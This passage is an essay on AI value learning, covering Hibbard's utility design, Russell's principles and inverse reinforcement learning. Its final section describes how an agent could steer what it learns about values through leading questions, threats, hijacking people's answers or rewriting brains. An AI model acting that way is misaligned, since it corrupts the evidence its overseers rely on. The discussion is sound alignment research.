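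Hibbard's rule, as stated, applies to people who are dead at the end of h_x, when the judging takes place. When h_x is the present, the people on the list are normally still alive, including those who would be dead in h'. Those who would be dead in h' rate that future by exploring a world without themselves. Their own wish to go on living protects them in this case, and the zero matters only if the agent later moves h_x forward.

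An explicit list also avoids having to define "human". Muehlhauser asked Hibbard whether the word covered infants, people with severe brain injuries, people with heavily enhanced minds, and minds copied onto computers. With a list, the designers can decide such cases one at a time for the people who exist now. Hibbard suggests that those already on the list decide later additions by consensus, which would let them keep others out.

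In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard said that the design could give some people's values more weight than others', for example to reward those who develop AI systems. He also thought that ordinary people might one day be unable to follow the debates of far more intelligent minds, and that AI systems maximising such a utility function might then replace direct democracy.

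Researchers have built much smaller systems on a similar plan. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes "virtual democracy", in which a system learns the preferences of the people affected by a decision, predicts what each would prefer among the current options, and combines the predictions. Its examples include allocating donated food and kidneys. Many such systems average everyone's learned preferences into one model. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead proposes keeping a model of each person and combining the outputs with a voting rule, which is closer to Hibbard's method. Its experiment used data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Each respondent had made only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate model of that person, and the voters in the experiment were countries instead of individuals.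 *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used language models as "digital twins" to predict people's views on policy proposals they had not rated. The modelled voters in these systems judge a few described options, whereas Hibbard's would have to judge whole worlds.

### An agent that observes and an agent that acts

The procedure needs an accurate model of people before the agent starts to act. Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents. A modelling agent, π_model, observes people and their surroundings for a period the designers choose, then outputs the model λ(h_m). An acting agent, π_act, uses this model to compute its utility function and choose its actions. The designers can make the initial utility function more accurate by giving the modelling agent more time or computing power.

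A model learned without any actions would contain little information about how people respond to them, but letting the modelling agent act would defeat the purpose. Hibbard instead has many surrogate agents act in its place. Each one talks to a single person and never communicates with the other surrogates, so none can build a model of society like that of his imagined company Omniscience. The modelling agent observes all these conversations and records the surrogates' actions as part of h_m.

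Hibbard proves that the modelling agent will report its model accurately and take no harmful actions alongside the report. The proof treats the report as the agent's only action. It treats the quantity the agent maximises as its utility. This quantity is the prior probability of a program q times the probability that q would produce the observations in the history h_m, so it depends only on q and h_m. The history is complete before the agent starts to compute, so no report can change it, and a false report cannot raise the agent's utility. The agent also has no equations for predicting what people will do with its report, so it can't shape the report to influence them.

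The proof works for the agent as defined. Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be so subtle. "Accurately" here means only that the agent reports the most probable program given h_m, and that program may still be wrong about people.

The proof also assumes that the agent carries out the stated calculation. Developers would train a network to approximate it, and training could produce a network that does something else. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this gap for a system that, like Hibbard's modelling agent, is supposed to predict the world without trying to change it. They train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. They argue that causing serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in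 a coordinated way across many questions, that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours them. From assumptions of this kind, they prove that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor.

The result doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse a truthful predictor. It also depends on a way to separate facts from people's claims in the training data, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no finished algorithm. Still, their work clarifies that ignorance of how people would react to a report is the weaker safeguard in Hibbard's proof, because a useful model of society must be able to predict those reactions. Bengio and colleagues let their predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, and rely on the fact that training never rewards it for causing those effects.

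Hibbard also assumes that the surrogates are safe and have human-level intelligence, so the designers must already have solved a smaller version of the safety problem. A surrogate that talks to one person for years could change that person's opinions, and the modelling agent would then learn the changed opinions as the person's values.

The proof doesn't extend to the acting agent. Hibbard wants that agent to relearn its model regularly, perhaps at every time step, from a history that includes the results of its own actions. A later version of the design adds a training period in which the designers force the acting agent to try self-improvement and self-protection, so that it learns how these affect utility before it is free to choose them. Hibbard says he has no proof that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

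### Would the acting agent cause human extinction?

Hibbard argues that the acting agent would not wipe out humanity. According to the 2012 paper, every sane person gives human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so the agent's utility function does too. Because the agent acts only to increase utility, it will not cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing something else. Hibbard extends this reasoning to anything that a large majority of people abhor.

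In their dialogue, Muehlhauser challenged the claim about what people value. Most people think that some fates are worse than death, and some philosophers think extinction would be an improvement. David Benatar argues that it is better never to have been born, and many negative utilitarians, who want above all to minimise suffering, think a painless end would be good. Hibbard replied that natural selection doesn't produce creatures who generally want not to exist, and that a powerful AI could offer suffering people solutions other than death. But he weakened his claim from "maximally" to "nearly maximal" negative value. Muehlhauser then asked whether "human values" included the conclusions people reach through philosophical reflection or only the drives that evolution gave them, and Hibbard ended the dialogue without answering.

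*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports surveys of two American samples and one Chinese sample. In these samples, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 6.5% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. When 251 Americans rated how bad it would be from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "extremely bad", the average was 5.56. About a third of respondents did not call extinction bad, so the claim about every sane person is false unless none of them are sane. Hibbard's simulated judges might rate extinction as worse than these respondents did, though, because a visit to an empty world is much more vivid than a survey question.

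A crude calculation shows how such disagreement would affect the combined score. Suppose everyone in the larger American sample who called extinction bad rated it 0, everyone who called it good rated it 1, and everyone else rated it 0.5. The average would be about 0.20, which is low but not close to the minimum, and it could exceed the score of a future in which most people were miserable.

Some people may also think extinction is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes this view, which holds that extinction is bad mainly because it would kill everyone now alive. Judges who held this view would rate both outcomes close to zero, so an agent choosing between them would have little reason to save the survivors.

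The last step of the argument has a more serious problem. An agent that maximises expected utility can accept a risk of extinction even if every judge rates extinction at zero. Suppose people would rate the result of a safe plan at 0.6 and the result of an ambitious plan at 0.7 if it succeeds. If these ratings stay the same over time, the agent prefers the ambitious plan as long as its chance of causing extinction is below about 14%. Applying the logarithmic f lowers this limit only to about 11%.

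Few people would accept odds like that for such a small improvement. They cannot express this on the scale, because extinction can never be rated more than 0.6 below a future rated 0.6. The agent would refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk only if they rated the two plans within about a thousandth of each other, which few people would do when asked for a number between 0 and 1. Hibbard's argument therefore shows at most that the agent would not choose certain extinction when it had a better-rated option, and only if it correctly predicted that extinction would follow.

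### Objections that Hibbard accepts

Hibbard grants that people judge a future less accurately by exploring it than by living through it. He still expects them to recognise a catastrophe and to learn a good deal about their health, freedom and happiness. That is plausible for hunger or imprisonment, but a life could seem pleasant during a short visit and become tedious over forty years. The agent could get better-informed ratings by asking people who had lived through the future, but it could have altered those people.

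He also accepts that human preferences break the rules that a utility function has to follow. Someone might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Numbers can't form such a cycle, so asking the person to give each option a number produces a consistent ranking, but the numbers will contradict at least one of those choices. The procedure removes the inconsistency without determining which choice was the mistake.

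The design is also intrusive, because the agent has to model everyone on the list closely enough to predict what they would say about futures they have never considered. Hibbard admits this goes against his own somewhat libertarian instincts. He suggests a contract in which people consent to be modelled in return for having their values represented. But anyone who refused would live under an agent that ignored their judgements, so it would be hard to call the consent free. In the 2012 paper he hoped someone would find a design that protected people's interests while letting them minimise their contact with the AI.

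Hibbard says that this universe does not have enough resources to compute his equations exactly. Even an agent with only two possible actions and two possible observations has about a million possible histories to rate ten steps ahead, and for each one it would have to interview every person on the list many times. Hibbard suggests rating a random sample of histories and splitting the model into parts, so that interviewing one person would not require simulating everyone else.

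### Comparison with Russell's three principles

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) bases safe AI on three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. In an essay that October, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) argued that the design in his 2012 paper closely matched these principles. He described his paper as largely forgotten and said he saw Russell's agreement as a form of vindication, so he was not a neutral judge.

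The two proposals have the same objective. Both learn about preferences from people's behaviour, and both would involve showing people possible futures. Russell suggests films of future lives, whereas Hibbard prefers visualisations that people can explore. Hibbard acknowledges that his paper should have cited research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. He also calls his function f "a hack", though he sees no good theoretical alternative.

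The match is weaker on uncertainty. Hibbard argues that his agent knows nothing about human preferences until it has learned a model, and that the acting agent takes over only afterwards. But in Russell's own summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine needs to remain uncertain while it acts and still be able to receive evidence. If no more evidence could arrive, it could average over the possible preferences and maximise the result, so it would behave like a machine with a fixed goal.

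A small example shows the difference. Suppose an agent could turn a wood into a park. It thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana would rate the park 1 and a 40% chance that she would rate it 0, and she would rate the untouched wood 0.5 in either case. Building the park without asking has an expected rating of 0.6. If the agent asks first and builds only if she approves, the expected rating is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

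Russell's machine therefore asks the person. Russell cites a related result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never has a reason to stop that person from switching it off.

Hibbard's acting agent would not ask Ana first. In his equations, the probabilities of her possible values come from the evaluator history h_x, which ends before the agent acts. If she objects tomorrow, the agent's current utility function still values the park at 0.6. Under that function, asking first is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, because it might lead the agent to leave the wood alone, which is worth 0.5. The agent would learn from Ana's objection when it next updated its utility function, but its current function gives it no reason to wait for that.

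Hibbard also claims that his agent follows Russell's advice to give every logically possible preference some probability, because it uses Bayesian reasoning. The agent starts with many programs but then keeps only the most probable one, so any values that this program rules out have no weight until the agent learns a new model.

Neither proposal settles how to combine the preferences of different people. Russell lists this among the open problems of his approach, along with how to compare one person's preferences with another's, what to do about the preferences of evil people, and how to treat people who care mainly about being better off than others.

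## Why behaviour does not determine what people value

Russell's machines would learn what people want mainly by watching what they do, an approach studied in the field of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns an amount of reward to each event, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function they seem to be pursuing.

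In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour and found that it has far too many solutions. A function that gives every event the same reward fits anything a person could do, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Many less trivial functions also fit the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes the constant reward, but it would make a person who is nearly indifferent between two jobs appear to strongly prefer the one she takes.

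### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains when the data are unlimited and the person behaves just as the learner assumes. It lists the changes to a reward function that would leave the data the same.

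One such change is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ to every situation, pays the person γΦ for entering a situation, and takes back Φ when she leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action a, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount from earlier sections. Suppose a woman walks past a café on her way to work. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the café and 0 everywhere else. Going in adds a bonus of 9. Coming out one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the time she goes in, so the two cancel. If she stays inside, she loses 1 per step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. The bonus never gives her a reason to change her route, so nobody could detect it by watching her.

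Another change moves reward between the possible results of a single action. If a bus is equally likely to go to the beach or the museum, a passenger's behaviour reveals only the average value of the two trips. An average of 5 could mean 5 for each, or 10 for the beach and 0 for the museum, or the reverse.

The table gives the main results. A "noisily rational" person usually takes the better option and makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

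| Evidence | What remains open with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the results of one action |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | These rewards and the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order |

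Surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose a patient always ranks a cure above a partial treatment, and the partial treatment above nothing. A doctor can't infer from this ranking whether she would give up the partial treatment for an even chance of a cure or nothing. If she sometimes ranks the options wrongly, and does so more often when she values them about equally, the doctor can infer from her error rates how much more she values one option than another. But this works only if her errors follow the assumed pattern exactly.

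The ambiguity is often harmless. If an agent only needs the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the environment where it collected its data, most kinds of evidence are enough, because every reward function that fits the evidence has the same best policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception whenever outcomes are uncertain, as the example of the patient shows.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the bus company starts sending every bus to the beach, the learner cannot tell whether the passenger will be pleased. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the results of actions change, the learned reward function can favour any behaviour. This is a serious limitation for a powerful AI, because such an AI would change what people's actions lead to. However, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a learner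 can recover a noisily rational person's reward function, up to a constant, by seeing her act under two different discounts or in sufficiently different environments. If the woman on her way to work began to discount by 0.8, the café bonus would no longer cancel out, and a change in her route could reveal the bonus.

### Someone who might want the opposite

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their wants into actions. The usual rule for noisily rational choice is

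P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

where P(a) is the probability of choosing a, and β measures how reliably the person chooses what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option.

Suppose she picks A over B 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so exp(β(R(A) − R(B))) = 9, and β times the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. Many combinations give this product:

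| β | R(A) − R(B) | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | She cares a fair amount about getting A and is a rather careless chooser |
| 10 | 0.22 | She cares slightly and is a very careful chooser |
| −1 | −2.2 | She prefers B and reliably does what she disvalues |

Watching her choose a million times would make the 2.2 figure more precise but would not help separate β from the reward. Adding a third option, C, gives information only about the relative sizes of the reward gaps. If she picks B over C 75% of the time, the product for that pair is ln 3, or about 1.1, so in every row of the table the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C.

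In every row with positive β, she prefers A. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes the wrong positive β still ranks all policies correctly. An agent that served only her could therefore ignore the error, but one that added up many people's values would give her ten times as much weight if it assumed β was 1 rather than 10.

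The theorem doesn't cover negative values of β. Nobody would believe that a person disvalues everything she does, but her choices are just as probable in the last row as in the others, so the reason for rejecting that explanation must come from something other than her choices. In some parts of life, a person may disvalue what she does. To someone who only counts cigarettes, a smoker who lights up every day and wishes she didn't looks like a person who enjoys smoking and is good at getting what she wants.

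### Why simpler explanations are not better ones

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend this problem from a single number β to every possible way of making mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for any errors and biases the person has. The pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation, and watching her for longer would not help.

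Without assumptions about how a person plans, every reward function fits their policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. An agent that tries to serve the person without further assumptions could do very badly, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Hibbard's agent chooses its environment model in this way. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

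- The person wants nothing. Her reward is always 0, and her planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action that π selects and 0 for any other, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything she does. Her reward is −1 for the action that π selects and 0 for any other, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

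When a beginner at chess blunders away her queen, most people would say she wants to win but plays badly. Under the absurd pairs, she moves by reflex, or plays flawlessly with the aim of making exactly these moves, or hates each move and always makes it.

The proof measures simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Take the simplest pair that fits, (p, R). Applying p to R gives π, so a program that describes this pair needs only one more instruction to describe π. A few further instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs. Therefore

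K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The value of c depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the correct pair had a one-letter name. In any ordinary language, c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that the problem persists if the measure of simplicity includes the time a program takes to run.

The pair that most people would accept is probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this only informally and call it a conjecture. An acceptable pair has to record where a person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of what someone paid doesn't show how much of the price was a mistake. People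 also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists asked participants about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Even if the acceptable pair were simple, its opposite would be nearly as simple. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. For example, the chess beginner who wants to win and plays badly makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose and makes the opposite mistakes.

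With Hibbard's weights, a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another, so a small c doesn't guarantee that the absurd pairs and the sensible one are equally likely. But there is no reason to expect the difference to make the right answer more probable, because a program that searches for the smallest number is as short as one that searches for the largest.

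This ambiguity is worse than the one created by the café bonus because watching the person in more environments cannot remove it, since the policy π already covers every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A learner can still learn someone's values, but only if it starts with assumptions about the mistakes people make.

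### Modelling people's mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote some of these assumptions into a program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). The program allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of an outcome d days away is divided by 1 + kd. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. She also prefers $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

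The researchers applied the program to people walking around a small town to find a meal. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor plan if she wants the café, because she doesn't reach it, and a poor plan if she wants a doughnut, because an identical shop is nearer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. The program compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, random error and ability to foresee temptation, and uses Bayes' theorem to find which ones best explain a route. Its main explanations for Alice's route are that she failed to foresee the temptation or that she acts very randomly.

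In another case, the person ate doughnuts on two walks and went to the café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, which is not much better than a guess, but the probability rises if the program starts from the assumption that people seldom act at random. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error.

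Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, after showing them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. This shows that the program can reason somewhat as people do. It is weaker evidence that the program or the participants are right about what Alice values, because the researchers used human judgement as the standard. In terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers decided in advance which mistakes a person could make, and the participants shared that view.

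Designers might prefer the system to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this by training a model of the planner along with the reward function. Sometimes this gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But a trainable planner is only an approximation, and using one lost much more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Their method doesn't contradict the theorem, since Armstrong and Mindermann describe it as starting from a noisily rational planner and adjusting from there.

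A known bias can even help a learner infer what someone values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever prize she values more, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more, so a learner who knows she is an optimist can tell which one she prefers.

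### How wrong the model of a person can be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in it grow. Skalse and Abate (2022) found that a learner that assumes perfect optimality has no protection against any error in that assumption. Assuming noisy rationality is safer. If the goal is only to find the best policy, the learner can do so whenever the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential rule. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because the action she takes most often is the one she regrets.

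They also supposed that a slightly wrong discount would lead to a slightly wrong reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, proves that it may not. The paper defines the distance between two reward functions as 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. If the learner's discount differs from the person's at all, nothing can guarantee that the distance between the learned reward function and the person's is below 0.5. The same is true of errors about what people's actions lead to.

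In the café example, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 cannot tell whether the woman has a hidden bonus for entering the café, or how large it is. If the learner adopts a reward function with Φ = 1,000, entering earns a reward of 900. If her true discount is 0.89, the penalty for leaving is worth only 890 at the time of entry, so each visit seems to be worth an extra 10. A larger Φ would increase this false gain, and a large enough Φ would make it outweigh everything she really cares about.

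Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, and no realistic set of observations would distinguish them. In this simple case the error does little harm, because neither person cares much about the choice.

These are worst-case results. Hardly anyone wants a reward of 900 that she has to give back a moment later, and a learner that considered only plausible reward functions might never adopt one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that the learner must still consider the true reward function. Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred rewards,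 but the errors shrank as the models improved.

Most of this work also assumes that the person already knows how to get what she wants. A beginner on a bicycle falls off often, but an observer shouldn't conclude that she likes falling. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. They consider learners with "no regret", whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and learners who gradually become noisily rational. For each kind, they either prove that an inference method meets a stated standard or show that no such guarantee is possible. Guarantees that depend on eventual improvement will be least useful for decisions that people make only a few times, such as whom to marry or which career to follow.

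### Assumptions that separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann propose supplying normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The researchers hope that a small set of assumptions would be enough and that a system could learn the rest from data.

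One possible assumption concerns how a decision works inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand of Bob's could beat her full house, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will.

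Her reasoning would show which she wants. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants Bob to win. But an observer would have to work out, without any labels, which part of her brain represents "my chance of winning", a problem like finding diamonds or people in an AI's learned model. In practice, Alice's friends could also watch her on other evenings, when she knows what Bob is holding, but they would interpret what they saw with the same shared assumptions.

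Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence, such as choices, comparisons and conversation. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. Within a single environment, though, most sources have similar gaps. Talking to people doesn't avoid the planner problem either, because speech is behaviour. If the chess beginner says that she wants to win, a planner can produce that sentence from a desire to lose. The sentence becomes evidence about her aims once the learner assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about them, which is a reasonable assumption but another normative one.

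A more recent reply uses some of a person's values to infer others. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about many things they never have occasion to act on. He does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values.

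His proposal is to represent values as a network in which some things are valuable because they lead to others. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the person feels about o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference she expects o to make through a further outcome x. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that a vaccine would lower her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −4 − (−10), or 6. A standard learner that sees her get the injection might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no way to infer that she would also like to avoid the flu by other means.

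This is a promising way to predict how people would react to new technologies or unprecedented disasters, where there is no past behaviour to learn from. But it addresses a different gap from Armstrong and Mindermann's. The network extends values that the learner already has by assuming that people want whatever they believe will serve their deeper aims. If the learner had those deeper values reversed, the network would spread the error to everything else. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because he thinks it is almost harmless, the network can represent both what he wants and what he would want if he knew better, but it doesn't determine which the AI should serve.

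### Does predicting what people say avoid the problem?

Hibbard's procedure only has to predict how a person would rate a future, so it never divides her into a planner and a reward function. Every planner–reward pair that fits her behaviour predicts the same rating. The procedure therefore gives the same result whether she wants to win at chess or is a perverse player who wants to lose.

That is an advantage, and it means that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't prevent the calculation. But the procedure gets this advantage by making a normative assumption of its own, that the number a person reports for a future is how much she values it. Although reports can be wrong too, relying on them seems better than counting cigarettes in the smoker's case, since she would presumably rate a future in which she had quit above one in which she hadn't.

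The experiment with swapped photographs, described earlier, is an example of what psychologists call choice blindness. Most of the men picked one woman and then defended choosing the other. A perfect model of such a man would correctly predict both responses, but its designers would still have to decide which one expressed his preference. Hibbard's procedure would take whichever answer the interview happened to produce.

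The rating itself can also be influenced. If the last digits of a social security number can affect the price people will pay for chocolate, an irrelevant number in a simulated interview could affect how they rate a future. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values. A more accurate environment model would reproduce these effects more faithfully. The designers could run each interview with many different orders and wordings and average the results, but they would have to decide which wordings were fair, and they could not learn this from the model.

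The way an interview is arranged is very unlikely to make people prefer a famine to a prosperous future. It would matter more among futures that people rated almost equally, and an agent that searched through many pleasant futures might choose the one whose rating the arrangement had raised most.

### Whether a preference is a value

Even if people's choices and reports agreed perfectly, a value learner might still need to look for something else. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objects to defining values as preferences, where a preference is whatever determines a person's decision between options. Economists find this definition convenient because it lets them ignore the reasons behind a decision. Sotala thinks an AI serving human values would need to know those reasons.

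One of Sotala's examples is a test called Less Is More. A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receives the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the larger tray even though they understand the rule. If their choices defined their preferences, they would prefer fewer treats, but Sotala doubts that they would agree. An addict may also want a drug and wish they didn't want it. Brain research suggests that wanting and liking are separate processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other.

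Preferences also provide no guidance when circumstances change. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed sensible because landowners lost little and a new form of travel became possible. A learner given only people's preference for landownership to extend upwards without limit could not have worked this out.

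Sotala's alternative draws on reinforcement learning as a theory of the brain. Some experiences, such as food, pain or certain emotions, are rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. The brain learns which situations tend to lead to them, groups similar situations into concepts, and attaches good or bad feelings to those concepts. Sotala proposes that these emotionally charged concepts are our values. Someone who has been assaulted in a street may come to dread that street, and a person raised with strict rules about purity may feel that breaking them is wrong without being able to say why. A value learner would first map what each person finds rewarding, then map the feelings they attach to each concept, and use both to predict how they would judge new situations.

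Sotala's theory explains why values change and how they extend to new cases, which a bare list of preferences cannot do. Hibbard's ratings share some of this weakness. The simulated person can use her reasons when she chooses a rating, but the agent receives only the number. Sotala acknowledges, however, that his theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He concentrates on liking because, intuitively, what people enjoy matters more than what they merely feel driven to do. Many people would agree, but someone who feels driven to finish a novel that gives her no pleasure might not.

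## When an agent can steer what it learns about values

The inference methods described so far mostly treat learning and acting as separate tasks. An agent that worked among people for years would have to do both at once, so its actions would affect the evidence it received about their values. If some values were easier to satisfy than others, the agent could have a reason to learn the easier ones.

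An agent that learned about values by asking questions could steer what it learned in many ways. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggested that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use leading questions. It could also choose its examples. People tend to judge pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person differently from pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are similar in structure. An agent that generalised from a few such verdicts could ask about whichever case supported the conclusion it wanted. A more powerful agent could threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and send itself the answers.

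### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the value learner a pool of possible utility functions and a rule, P(u | h), for the probability that u is the correct one after the interaction history h. The designers write this rule, and in doing so they decide what counts as evidence about values. The agent scores a history by averaging over the pool,

U(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h)

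and chooses the action with the highest expected score over the histories that might follow.

This sum uses the probabilities at the end of the history, after the agent has finished learning. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, delivering to the right place is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. Under the drone's present, evenly split values, a delivery to either place is worth 0.5, so checking first would only reduce the total to 0.4. Dewey's formula instead uses the values the drone will have after checking, which make the delivery worth 1 and the total 0.9, so the drone checks.

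Hibbard points out that Dewey's sum is itself a fixed utility function, U, since it gives every history a number. The agent maximises U from the start, even though it appears to change its values. Hibbard concludes that unless designers have a specific mechanism for P(u | h), they may as well begin with U. His own three-argument function has such a mechanism, because it obtains people's values from the learned environment model.

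The remark is correct, but it means a history can get a high score in two ways. It can go well by the utility function that people would want the agent to have, or it can contain evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Both raise U, and the agent has no other standard for preferring the first.

*Value learners and wireheading* proposes a test for whether an agent would steer what it learns. In its example, an AI flags every 9 in a collection of handwritten digits and learns from human corrections what counts as a good flag. The AI is then given a magic button that rewrites human brains. Even though an AI that sorts digits seems harmless, its design is faulty if pressing the button would raise its expected utility, perhaps because people would then approve of every flag. The essay suggests having the agent predict its future updates with a model that leaves out its own influence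 on them. The agent would then expect no gain from pressing the button, though the essay describes this approach as a kind of doublethink.

### Cake or Death

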